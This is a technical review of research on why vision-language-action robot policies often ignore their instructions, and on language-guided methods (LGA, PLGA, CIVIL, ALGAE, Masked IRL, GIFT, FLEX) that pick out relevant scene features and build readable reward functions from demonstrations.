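In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language-action model on single movements such as "move upward to approach the target". They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint state fixed. With the matching image, 98 of 100 predicted movements went in the instructed direction. Without an image, 63 did. With an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement, only 35 did, fewer than random guessing would give.

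### Two routes from the instruction to the action

Some VLAs still use language when they fail, but in the wrong way. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed LIBERO scenes or instructions and compared the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations. In 69 per cent of 381 trials, π0.5 repeated a familiar behaviour. Sometimes this behaviour came from a demonstrated task other than the one that belonged to the scene, so the new words had changed the robot's choice without leading it to the right action. Only 4 per cent of trials produced no coherent movement.

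The policy also still responded to vision at close range, with the arm following the target object when the researchers moved it by 10 centimetres. In nine trials they swapped two objects and shifted them, and each time the arm tracked the wrong object, which was now where the requested object had been. The policy was using the camera to guide the arm rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but in the swap trials it had already chosen the wrong object.

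Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two shortcuts by recording where the gripper first closed. They kept each scene unchanged but asked for an object that had stood somewhere else in its own training scenes. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA used the scene shortcut, going to the scene's original target every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly used the instruction shortcut, going to the requested object's position in training in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 trials, respectively.

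This may explain an apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 mostly went for the original object. In LIBERO's Object suite, targets stand in one of only two places during training. A robot that goes to where the requested object stood in training will therefore often find the scene's original target there, so the object it picks up doesn't always show which shortcut it took.

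Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction reaches the action inside π0.5. The network splits images, text and actions into small units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets one token draw information from others. The word "butter" can influence the action in two ways:

- On the grounding route, image tokens draw on the word, and action tokens then draw on those image tokens. This can direct the arm to the butter's current position.
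- On the direct route, action tokens draw on the instruction without going through the image. This can retrieve the place where the butter stood in training.

The researchers moved the requested object, then blocked the grounding route and the direct route one at a time without changing the image or instruction. They counted only reaches that a memorised location could not explain. The unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the grounding route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 could therefore locate the object and was partly using its location, but the direct route often overrode that information.

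With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so training does not favor either one.

### Remedies and how much they recover

One remedy is to add the missing combinations of scene, instruction and action to the training data. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added new instructions to existing recordings. A VLM proposed something else the robot could have done at a given moment, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway. A simpler policy, trained on commands such as "turn left", supplied the matching movement. Human judges found only about 70 per cent of the new labels fully correct, but training on them roughly doubled success in navigation and doubled success at handling objects when there were several plausible targets. With only one plausible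 target, the extra labels made little difference, as the table example would suggest.

Chen and colleagues instead kept the instruction and changed the scene so that it required a different movement. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted demonstrations, replayed the new movements and kept those that succeeded. They also trained on each original together with its altered version. Average success for π0.5 rose from 36 to 59 per cent with swapped objects, but only from 21 to 28 per cent with changed instructions.

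The researchers trained a real robot arm on either 400 demonstrations in one layout or 400 spread over four layouts. At positions absent from training, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with one layout and 35 of 40 with four. The robot also has to see which movement a scene requires. When the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, the images changed so little that success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

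Guidance tries to strengthen the effect of the words without retraining the policy. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

**guided action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words)**

Suppose a bowl is on a robot's right, and the robot would move −1.0 (left) without words and −0.2 with the instruction "pick up the bowl". Guidance multiplies the difference between these actions, 0.8, by a weight ω and adds the result to the action without words. With ω = 1.5, the guided action is −1.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = +0.2, so the robot moves right. On LIBERO-CF, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent, or to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the action without words.

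This method amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the instruction shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of soup, the unmodified π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials, but with this guidance it did so in 5. The guided model mostly closed the gripper on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

Their alternative measures each route's effect separately at every step of generating a movement, then adds five times the grounding effect and subtracts the direct effect. When objects were moved, the average success rate across three LIBERO suites rose from 31.7 to 44.7 per cent, while Fang and colleagues' method lowered it to 29.6. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the factor of five using trials that overlapped with the evaluation.

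Lian and colleagues changed the training objective. Their network uses 64 special tokens to pass information to the part that generates actions, and it processes each training example twice. In the first pass, the tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image, and training rewards the network when they make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. In the second pass, they come after the instruction, so they can draw on both. Only the second pass controls the robot after training.

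The method raised the success rate from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent on SimplerEnv and from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent on RoboCasa, but higher scores on these benchmarks do not necessarily mean that the robot follows the words more closely. A test with real vegetables is more informative because the demonstrations for all four vegetables came from the same scene. In that test, the number of successful trials rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

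Lin and colleagues removed images from an early stage of training. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short segments, each with a simple description of the movement, and trained a model to predict the movement from the description and the robot's joint state. They then trained it with images on the final tasks. In three real tasks, the starting scene was the same for every target, so the instruction had to specify which button, shelf position or grid cell to use. Average success was 38.3 per cent without the early stage and 81.7 per cent with it. When the early stage included the segments' images, success was only 48.3 per cent, so the gain did not come just from extra data. Each figure is based on 60 trials.

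After the early stage of training, the model moved in the instructed direction in 99 of 100 cases without an image. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the test with a conflicting image after the final training, so it remains unclear whether the model would still follow the words over the image.

### A word in the network may not control the arm

Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activations, to identify the object named in the instruction from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probe was almost always right, even though the robots rarely went for that object. These robots would therefore score well on the feature "which object I asked for" under Bobu and colleagues' alignment formula.

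The probe read activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, so its result shows mainly that the network had kept the name. To follow the instruction, the network must also link the name to an object in the image. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but π0.5's attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce.

Zhang and colleagues found that in π0.5, attention from an object's name usually followed the object when it was moved, but not for BBQ sauce. Their guidance did not help with BBQ sauce, presumably because there was no reliable link between the name and the object to amplify. The robot's failure looked much the same from the outside whether it had lost that link or overridden it.

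High scores for following instructions in familiar scenes are weak evidence that a word controls behaviour, because a robot using any of the three rules in the table example would score well. A better test is to ask for the bowl in a scene where people have always asked for the mug, then move the mug and ask for it.

A robot may follow the words for a destination but ignore the words for an object, so each kind of word needs its own test. After Chen and colleagues added scenes with varied destinations, π0.5 wrongly used the old destination in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. It still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object, because every training instruction in that suite had mentioned a bowl.

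## Can a language model pick out which parts of a scene matter?

A policy that receives an image and an instruction together may learn to ignore the instruction. The instruction can instead be used to remove irrelevant objects from the image before the policy sees it. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify these objects, because language models have considerable general knowledge about what objects are for. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), produces a state abstraction, which is a reduced description of the scene that keeps what matters for the task.

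### From an instruction to a reduced scene

LGA has three steps:

1. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the image and a captioner names them, which gives a list of features in words.
2. A language model reads the list and the instruction and keeps the relevant features.
3. An image editor turns the shorter list back into a picture, a mask in which the pixels of the kept objects are 1 and all others are 0.

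The policy then learns from demonstrations which action goes with which mask. Ordinary imitation learning with instructions and LGA minimise very similar errors:

**ordinary error = average of ‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖²**

**LGA error = average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²**

Here, s is the image, ℓ is the instruction, a is the demonstrated action, π is the policy, and f is the three steps above. In LGA, the words affect the policy only through the mask.

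Most of the experiments used VIMA, a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about each type and each texture separately. Every question gave the instruction and asked whether the target object could have that property, so one instruction took 110 questions. For "Bring me something I can drink water out of", GPT-4 kept two types, bowl and container, and every texture. In a scene with three objects, the steps would give:

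| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Named features | Wooden bowl, red pan, green letter R |
| Features kept | Wooden bowl |
| Input to the policy | The outline of the bowl on a blank background |

Two instructions that produce the same mask must produce the same action. If the only fruit on the table is an apple, "bring me a fruit" works as well as "bring me an apple", even if no demonstration used the word "fruit". The mask also removes the colour of the table, so the policy can't use that colour to guess the task. The policy could still learn to go wherever the bowl usually stood during training, so Peng and colleagues placed objects at random in one of four locations.

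### How well LGA works

The main comparison covered 13 tasks. In nine, the robot had to pick up an object and place it on a pallet; in two, rotate an object; and in two, sweep a block while avoiding an obstacle. The rotation tasks show why the method still needs demonstrations. It is easy to say which object to turn, but how far to turn it is easier to demonstrate than to describe.

Peng and colleagues trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each on 20 scenes. At every number of demonstrations, policies that used a list of relevant features, whether written by GPT-4 or a person, succeeded more often than policies that received the full image and the instruction. One of the competing policies also received the outlines of all the objects, so the list helped by selecting the relevant ones and not just by separating objects from each other.

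To measure the human effort, the researchers asked 18 people to list the relevant features themselves and also to correct lists drafted by GPT-4. Correcting a draft took significantly less time (p < 0.001). Policies based on the corrected drafts did about as well as those based on GPT-4's original answers.

These tests were easier than a real kitchen in one respect, because the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. Three of the researchers defined the correct objects for each test, so the results also depended on their view of what mattered. Their list for drinking water included the pan, but many people would agree with GPT-4, which left it out. For "a consonant that has any warm color on it", GPT-4 included the letter T, which was not on the researchers' list.

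GPT-4 made clearer mistakes with textures. For the same instruction, it kept dark red and green stripes but dropped red and green stripes. Asking about each texture separately makes this kind of inconsistency more likely. When the instruction asked for a vowel with multiple colours, it kept plain yellow. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but whether a pan counts as something to drink from would still be ambiguous.

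A second experiment tested how policies handle spurious correlations. In four tasks, the demonstrations showed the relevant objects in only some colours, such as red and blue. The test scenes then used new colours, such as pink, or added a distracting object. After 50 demonstrations, LGA policies did better than ordinary imitation learning, even though imitation learning had extra demonstrations with added noise to make it more robust. A version of LGA that gave the policy the kept features only as words, which don't show where an object is, did worse than the versions with a mask.

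In a third experiment, policies learned from scenes with one suitable object, such as a tomato or an apple, and were then tested with both on the table. LGA did better than ordinary imitation learning on familiar requests for one of the two and on the new request for "a fruit".

Finally, the researchers tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot learned to bring someone a piece of fruit and to throw away a drink, each from a single demonstration. At test time, the researchers changed the objects, for instance replacing a soda can with a water bottle, and added distractors such as brushes and drills. They report that Spot completed both tasks consistently but give no success rate. Most failures happened because the captioner couldn't describe an object that the segmentation model had found.

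### Inferring a preference that nobody stated

An instruction rarely mentions everything a person cares about. Someone who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep away from electronics, but LGA would leave a laptop out of its abstraction of the scene because the instruction gives no reason to include it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA; Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for such preferences in changes in the person's behaviour. PLGA compares pairs of demonstrations of the same task. If the movements differ by more than a set threshold but LGA reduces both scenes to the same abstraction, something the abstraction leaves out must have caused the difference.

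PLGA then tells GPT-4 what the two scenes have in common, what differs, and that the person moved differently. GPT-4 suggests preferences that could explain the change and gives each a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 1. PLGA adds the most likely preference to the question about which features matter. On Spot, the process worked roughly like this:

| Scene | Demonstrated path | LGA keeps | PLGA keeps |
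|---|---|---|---|
| Can, bin, shirt on the floor | Straight across | Can, bin | Can, bin |
| Can, bin, drill on the floor | Around the drill | Can, bin | Can, bin, drill |
| Can, bin, laptop on the floor | None (new scene) | Can, bin | Can, bin, laptop |

Spot avoided the laptop although it had only seen a demonstration of someone avoiding a drill.

In simulation, the researchers tested nine preferences that most people would share, such as picking ripe tomatoes or avoiding a hot stove. Each policy learned from 20 demonstrations, half of which included the decisive feature. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation learning, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the nine cases. With just five test scenes for each policy, the results varied a lot.

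PLGA can't infer someone's favourite food from common sense, so it can also ask them. It decides whether to ask by calculating the entropy of GPT-4's confidence scores, which is low when one explanation stands out and high when several are about equally likely. Scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while four scores of 0.25 have an entropy of 2 bits. With the researchers' threshold of 1.0, PLGA would accept the leading explanation in the first case and ask the person in the second. Entropy was higher for personal preferences than for the common ones (p = 0.005), although the researchers chose the threshold after seeing these results.

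Twelve people then tried two ways of expressing their preferences in six imagined situations, such as preparing for dinner guests. One was to describe the preference in a sentence, as in PLGA, and the other was to edit GPT-4's list of features, as in LGA. On seven-point scales, they rated describing the preference as less demanding mentally and physically. The differences were larger for effort, frustration and feeling rushed (all p < 0.001). They rated their own performance about the same with both methods.

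Peng and colleagues admit it's no surprise that people would rather write a sentence than check a list. In a more informative test, they trained policies from the sentences and judged them against the lists that the same people had edited by hand. These policies did better than those based on GPT-4's best guess, on LGA without any human input, or on ordinary imitation learning. The advantage over LGA was statistically significant.

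### Letting the teacher choose the objects

In *CIVIL*, the person giving the demonstrations, rather than a language model, decides what matters. They stick small printed markers on important objects and name objects aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". A segmentation model finds the named and marked objects in the recorded images, and the system blacks out everything else.

Training has two phases. First, an encoder and a policy learn from the masked images. Part of the encoder's output has to match the recorded marker positions, and the rest can hold anything that helps predict the demonstrated actions, such as whether a light is on. A second encoder then learns to produce the same features from the full images:

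**second encoder's error = sum of ‖features from masked image − features from full image‖²**

After training, the robot uses only the second encoder. It needs no markers, instructions, captioner or segmentation model while it works.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. When the block was in the middle, CIVIL almost always picked it up after 120 demonstrations, while every competing method succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. CIVIL also received the block's exact position during training, so this result shows the value of the whole method, not of language alone. In another task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a door if it was off. Position markers couldn't convey the state of the light, so the masks were needed. CIVIL again performed best, but plain imitation learning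 did surprisingly well.

The researchers also planted spurious correlations in four tasks on a real robot arm. In one task, a yellow cup stood behind the target button in every demonstration but not in every test. CIVIL had the highest success rate in all four tasks. A method that had to find the relevant objects while the robot was moving succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time in each task. One likely reason is that its segmentation model often lost track of objects when the gripper touched them.

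Naming and marking objects takes time that a teacher could use for more demonstrations. In one study, ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without naming and marking objects and about 9 with it. The researchers then trained one policy per condition, each on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77 per cent of trials and plain imitation learning in about 40 per cent. Participants found the markers and spoken instructions easy to use, but eight of the ten had interacted with robots before.

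### When the selection is wrong

All three methods can lose an object that matters, but they offer different chances to notice or repair the mistake.

| Error | LGA | PLGA | CIVIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captioner or segmenter misses an object | No automatic check, though one version also gives the policy the full image | No automatic check, and the missing object may also hide the reason for a detour | The teacher can mark the object during training |
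| The selection drops a relevant object | A person can edit the list | A change in demonstrated behaviour can prompt another look | The teacher may forget an object, and nothing prompts a correction |
| The person has an unusual preference | A person can edit the list | The robot asks if GPT-4 is unsure | The teacher can name the object |

PLGA relies on GPT-4's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide whether to ask a question, so it won't ask when GPT-4 is confident but wrong. Suppose someone steers around the drill because it's borrowed, not because it's electronic. If GPT-4 gave "avoid electronics" a score of 0.8, PLGA would accept that explanation without asking. The robot would then avoid the owner's laptop unnecessarily and might run over a borrowed vase. PLGA isn't designed to revise its estimate over repeated interactions, so later demonstrations wouldn't correct the mistake.

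Errors in finding objects need a different kind of check. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, erase distracting objects from the camera image and fill the gaps with artificial background before passing the image to an existing VLA. Their segmentation model might label a spatula as a spoon with a confidence of 0.6, but as a spatula with a confidence of 0.9. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.3, so the object probably isn't the spoon.

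Erasing 18 similar-looking objects around a spoon raised π0's success rate from 43.0 to 77.5 per cent. Without the check, the rate was 65.0 per cent because the system sometimes erased the real spoon. But in a task with a carrot and a plate, erasing the other objects made the policies worse. Song and colleagues suspect that the policies used the surroundings as visual anchors, since their training scenes were full of objects. If so, an object that is irrelevant to a person can still be useful to a policy that learned with it in view.

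A selection model's training labels can also teach it to overlook objects that matter. *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLM to mark relevant regions and draw a path for the gripper. In simulated cube stacking, the marked regions alone raised success from 33.5 to 65.6 per cent, and adding the path raised it to 73.6. To make the training labels, the researchers tracked points in robot videos and treated those that moved as relevant. These labels would include a mug in the gripper but would usually leave out a laptop that the robot avoids, because the laptop never moves.

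*TransMASK* (2026) uses the training signal from imitation, rather than language, to choose what to mask. This avoids a captioner's mistakes, but the method can learn spurious correlations from the demonstrations.

### What a readable list leaves out

People can read LGA's list before the robot moves. Someone who reads "can, bin" can see that the laptop is missing and add it before the robot hits it. This makes the list a simple form of report, though user studies would need to test whether people catch such gaps in practice.

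The list names objects but not what the robot should do about them. For "Sweep the block without touching the pan", LGA keeps the block and the pan, and the mask gives both the value 1, so the policy has to learn from demonstrations which to push and which to avoid. Peng and colleagues suggest that a graded map could mark areas to avoid, but they didn't test one.

Like a caption, the list also leaves out amounts, such as how far the mug should stay from the laptop. The LGA paper mentions that relative position is hard to capture this way, and the PLGA paper makes the same point about the distance a person keeps from an obstacle. PLGA detects that a person's path changed but not how, so it can't put that distance into words. Methods that build a reward function from named features can represent a distance directly.

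A single list of objects also doesn't show when each one matters. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a robot picks up an object and puts it in a container. The object matters most while the robot reaches for it, and the container matters most afterwards. A standard policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of simulated trials in clean scenes but only 14.0 per cent when similar objects and containers stood nearby.

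With three distractors of the same colour as the target, the policy picked up the correct object only 39.2 per cent of the time. When it did, it lifted and placed the object almost as reliably as before, so it had kept the skill but often applied it to the wrong object. The researchers then gave a policy a small picture of the item that mattered at each stage, along with other training aids, and success with distractors rose to 88.5 per cent. In a separate test, they replaced the picture of the target with one of a distractor. The robot then chose the distractor between 35 and 91 per cent of the time, up from at most 1 per cent. The picture influenced the choice, but in some conditions the policy usually didn't follow it.

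*ResCue* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on masks made from language. Its policy receives the full image with the mask as an extra cue. The test changed only the mask, not the trained policies. The figures are average success rates over 15 simulated tasks.

| Mask during the test | Success in per cent |
|---|---|
| Correct object | 56.5 |
| Correct object, with the outline distorted or shifted | 50.5 |
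| No mask | 46.9 |
| Wrong object | 24.6 |

A wrong mask hurt performance far more than no mask, so the selection does affect what the robot does. But the policy still completed nearly half the tasks without a mask, using other information in the image, so a list of the masked objects would not fully explain the robot's behavior.

LGA's stricter mask gives a firmer guarantee, because the policy can't react to anything the mask has removed from the image. But the policy is still a neural network, and it may ignore some of the remaining objects or use them in unexpected ways. Someone who reads "mug, laptop" can conclude that the colour of the wall won't change the robot's path, but not that the position of the laptop will.

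## Can a robot's objective be built from features named in words?

A reward function can tell a robot what to do about relevant objects, which a list of those objects can't, because it gives each feature a weight. The weight's sign shows whether the robot should seek or avoid the feature, and its size shows how much the feature matters. If the features also have names, a person could read the robot's objective as a short list of named features and their weights. In several recent methods, the features come from a language model and the weights from demonstrations.

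### How demonstrations set the weights

The simplest reward function is linear. For a path τ, such as one way of carrying a mug across a desk, it is:

**R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …**

Each φ is a feature summed along the path, and each θ is that feature's weight. Suppose a robot can choose between two paths that tilt the mug equally but pass the laptop at different distances. The laptop proximity feature is high when the mug is close to the laptop, and every weight is −1.

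| Path | Tilt | Laptop proximity | Reward from tilt alone | Reward from both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Around the laptop | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With tilt alone the paths tie. With both features, the path around the laptop wins.

Usually the robot has to infer the weights from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The standard maximum-entropy model assumes that people tend to choose good paths but make mistakes, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls:

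**P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))**

The sum covers every path the person could have taken. A real arm has too many possible paths to add up, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample of them.

With the two paths and weights above, the predicted probability of going around the laptop is e^−0.3 / (e^−0.3 + e^−0.9) = 0.65. If the person actually goes around nine times out of ten, a laptop weight of about −3.7 fits best, because it raises the predicted probability to 0.9. If tilt is the robot's only feature, the prediction stays at 0.5 whatever the weight, and more demonstrations won't change it. The robot also can't learn the weight of tilt from these demonstrations, because both paths tilt the mug equally.

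### Finding the missing feature

A robot that lacks a feature will often plan a different path from the one a person demonstrated. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use that difference to work out what is missing. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward function.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives this path, the demonstration and a description of the scene, and names one feature that explains what the person did better.
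3. GPT-4o writes code that computes the feature from the recorded positions and rotations.
4. Maximum-entropy IRL learns new weights for all the features.

The process ends when the robot's new path is close enough to the demonstration. In the mug example, the robot would start with tilt and might plan a path over the laptop. GPT-4o would name the distance to the laptop, and IRL would then find how much that distance matters.

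Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. After learning, they moved the object that mattered and scored the robot's new path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Preference | ALGAE | GPT-4o writes features and weights without demonstrations | Reward learned from the raw state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
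| Stay close to the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Keep the mug upright | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Stay away from the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The raw state had 97 numbers at each of 21 steps. A reward function learned from it did about as well as a random path, which scored between 0.34 and 0.38. Named features clearly helped, but ALGAE's lead over the plain language model was large only for the laptop. The lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores for the table and zero for the person.

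In simple mazes, ALGAE scored at least 0.99, while the versions that had GPT-4o list the features in advance scored between 0.72 and 0.90. Those versions tended to include many irrelevant features. The same thing happened with Spot, the four-legged robot, in a cluttered room. Without a demonstration to explain, GPT-4o wrote features for the robot's position relative to every object. ALGAE's advantage was larger with Spot than in simulation.

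A household robot would likely do worse than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, the researchers decided when to stop by comparing the robot's path with the demonstration using the true features, which a robot in use would not have. They suggest asking a person instead. Second, they prompted GPT-4o for a feature that code could compute from the robot's position relative to visible objects. This left fairly few candidates, and most of the true features were distances of that kind.

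### Marking what the reward should ignore

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses language to identify which quantities a robot's reward should ignore. The reward function is a neural network that receives an instruction and 19 numbers, including the positions and rotations of the robot's gripper and a laptop. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

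The obvious next step is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty during training:

**masking loss = Σ |reward after adding noise to an irrelevant number − reward before|**

If only the laptop matters and shifting the person's position changes the reward from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore the person's position. But if GPT-4o wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the network can still learn to use it when the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

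This tolerance was useful with GPT-4o's masks, where the penalty still helped but zeroing did poorly. With perfect masks, both approaches beat a network that received the instruction as an extra input. On average, the network without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well. The measure was how often the learned reward function picked the better of two paths.

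Instructions can be ambiguous too. Someone who says "Stay away" while steering around the laptop has not named the laptop, and the demonstration alone could also mean that they like curved paths. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked what the person meant. Its answers included the right instruction 76 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked GPT-4o's masks for precision, the share of the numbers it kept that were relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant numbers that it kept.

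| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but lost a few more of the relevant ones. Even clear instructions left some irrelevant numbers in. All three rows come from six simple preferences, each about the distance to one thing, so they may overstate how well the method works.

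On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the masks in Masked IRL reduced the chosen path's shortfall from the best path by 45 per cent. But the reward is still a neural network, so a person can read which quantities it was trained to ignore but not how it uses the rest.

### Carrying an objective over to new objects

A feature such as "distance to the paintbrush" is useless if the next scene has no paintbrush. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward function unchanged and translates the new scene into terms the function already covers. For example, after a person shows the robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, GPT-4o compares the demonstration with a path the person did not prefer and infers an intent, such as "pack art supplies". In a new scene, GPT-4o checks each object against that intent, mapping molding clay to "paintbrush" and a toothbrush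 to "distractor". The old reward function then scores the translated scene.

The person's intent determines which objects count as similar. A dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than molding clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush" than "molding clay" is. If the person were only setting aside painting supplies, an easel would belong with the paintbrush, but the clay would not.

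Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with more than 50 new objects on four tasks, again by checking whether the reward function picked the better of two paths. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20 per cent for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by prompting GPT-4o without an intent. The GPT-4o method is the most similar to GIFT, but it often missed objects that should have been matched.

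GIFT's weak point is inferring how general a person's intent is. Someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop might want the robot to avoid laptops, or to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer, and GIFT has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain. The translation is also all or nothing, so once the robot treats a pocket calculator as a laptop, it will take the same detour around both.

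### Editing features through corrections

ALGAE only adds features, Masked IRL rules out quantities, and GIFT broadens what a learned feature applies to. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, does all three. These operations address missing features, irrelevant features, and features at the wrong level of abstraction, respectively. A person watches the robot's current path and says or types what is wrong with it. FLEX determines the features from these corrections and uses demonstrations only to determine the weights.

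Suppose the robot tracks a bowl on the desk and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes its edits in this order:

| Operation | What GPT-4o does | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Checks whether the current features cover the correction and, if not, names a new one and writes its code | Bowl, laptop |
| GENERALIZE | Infers the intent and broadens any feature that the intent covers | Bowl, electronics |
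| MASK | Decides for each feature in turn whether the robot still needs it | Electronics |

The order matters because each operation works on the results of the one before, and any other order would need a second round. If GENERALIZE ran first, it would miss the laptop feature because ADD would not have created it yet. MASK comes last so that it evaluates features in their final form.

The researchers first tested FLEX in a 9-by-9 grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, and a fridge was irrelevant. They gave the robot a faulty set of features and one correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The seven scenarios cover every combination of three edits, which are adding a feature, broadening a feature, and dropping an irrelevant one. If the robot starts with its distances to the goal and the fridge, for example, it has to add the stove, broaden it to heat sources,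 and drop the fridge. The scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Long list, then masking | One request for a new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
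| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE can't remove the fridge feature, but it still scored 0.95 when that was the only fault, presumably because IRL gave the feature a weight near zero. It did much worse whenever a feature was too narrow, since adding features one by one doesn't turn "stove" into "heat source". The last column shows results for the same language model without the three separate steps. These were erratic, and the worst score was on the simplest task. A stronger model than GPT-4o might need less guidance.

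The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's own operations, so the scores show that the operations work when they are needed, but don't measure how often they would be needed in a home. The team also tested each operation separately in 105 trials. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6 per cent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 per cent and MASK in 3.8 per cent. If the errors were independent, about 83 per cent of corrections would be error-free, but only about 39 per cent of sequences of five corrections would be. Some errors do little harm, and later corrections can repair others, which may explain why the rewards stayed so high.

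### Five corrections in a row

The second test used a simulated Franka arm and a series of corrections, each starting from the features that the previous one had left. In the coffee version, the person wanted the robot to protect all electronics. The designers expected the sequence to run as follows:

| Stage | Objects that matter | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl (the person's mistake) |
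| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Phone, with the laptop gone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize from laptop to electronics |

In stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The person is satisfied because the behavior looks right, but the robot has no feature for the phone, and the fault shows only when someone takes the laptop away. A person who read the feature list would see "laptop" where they expected "electronics" and could correct it before any coffee spilled on the phone.

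On average across this sequence and two similar ones, with a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right reward function after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they added irrelevant features and fitted each new scene too closely. FLEX's early success suggests that it often generalized from the laptop to electronics as soon as someone mentioned the laptop, before stage 5.

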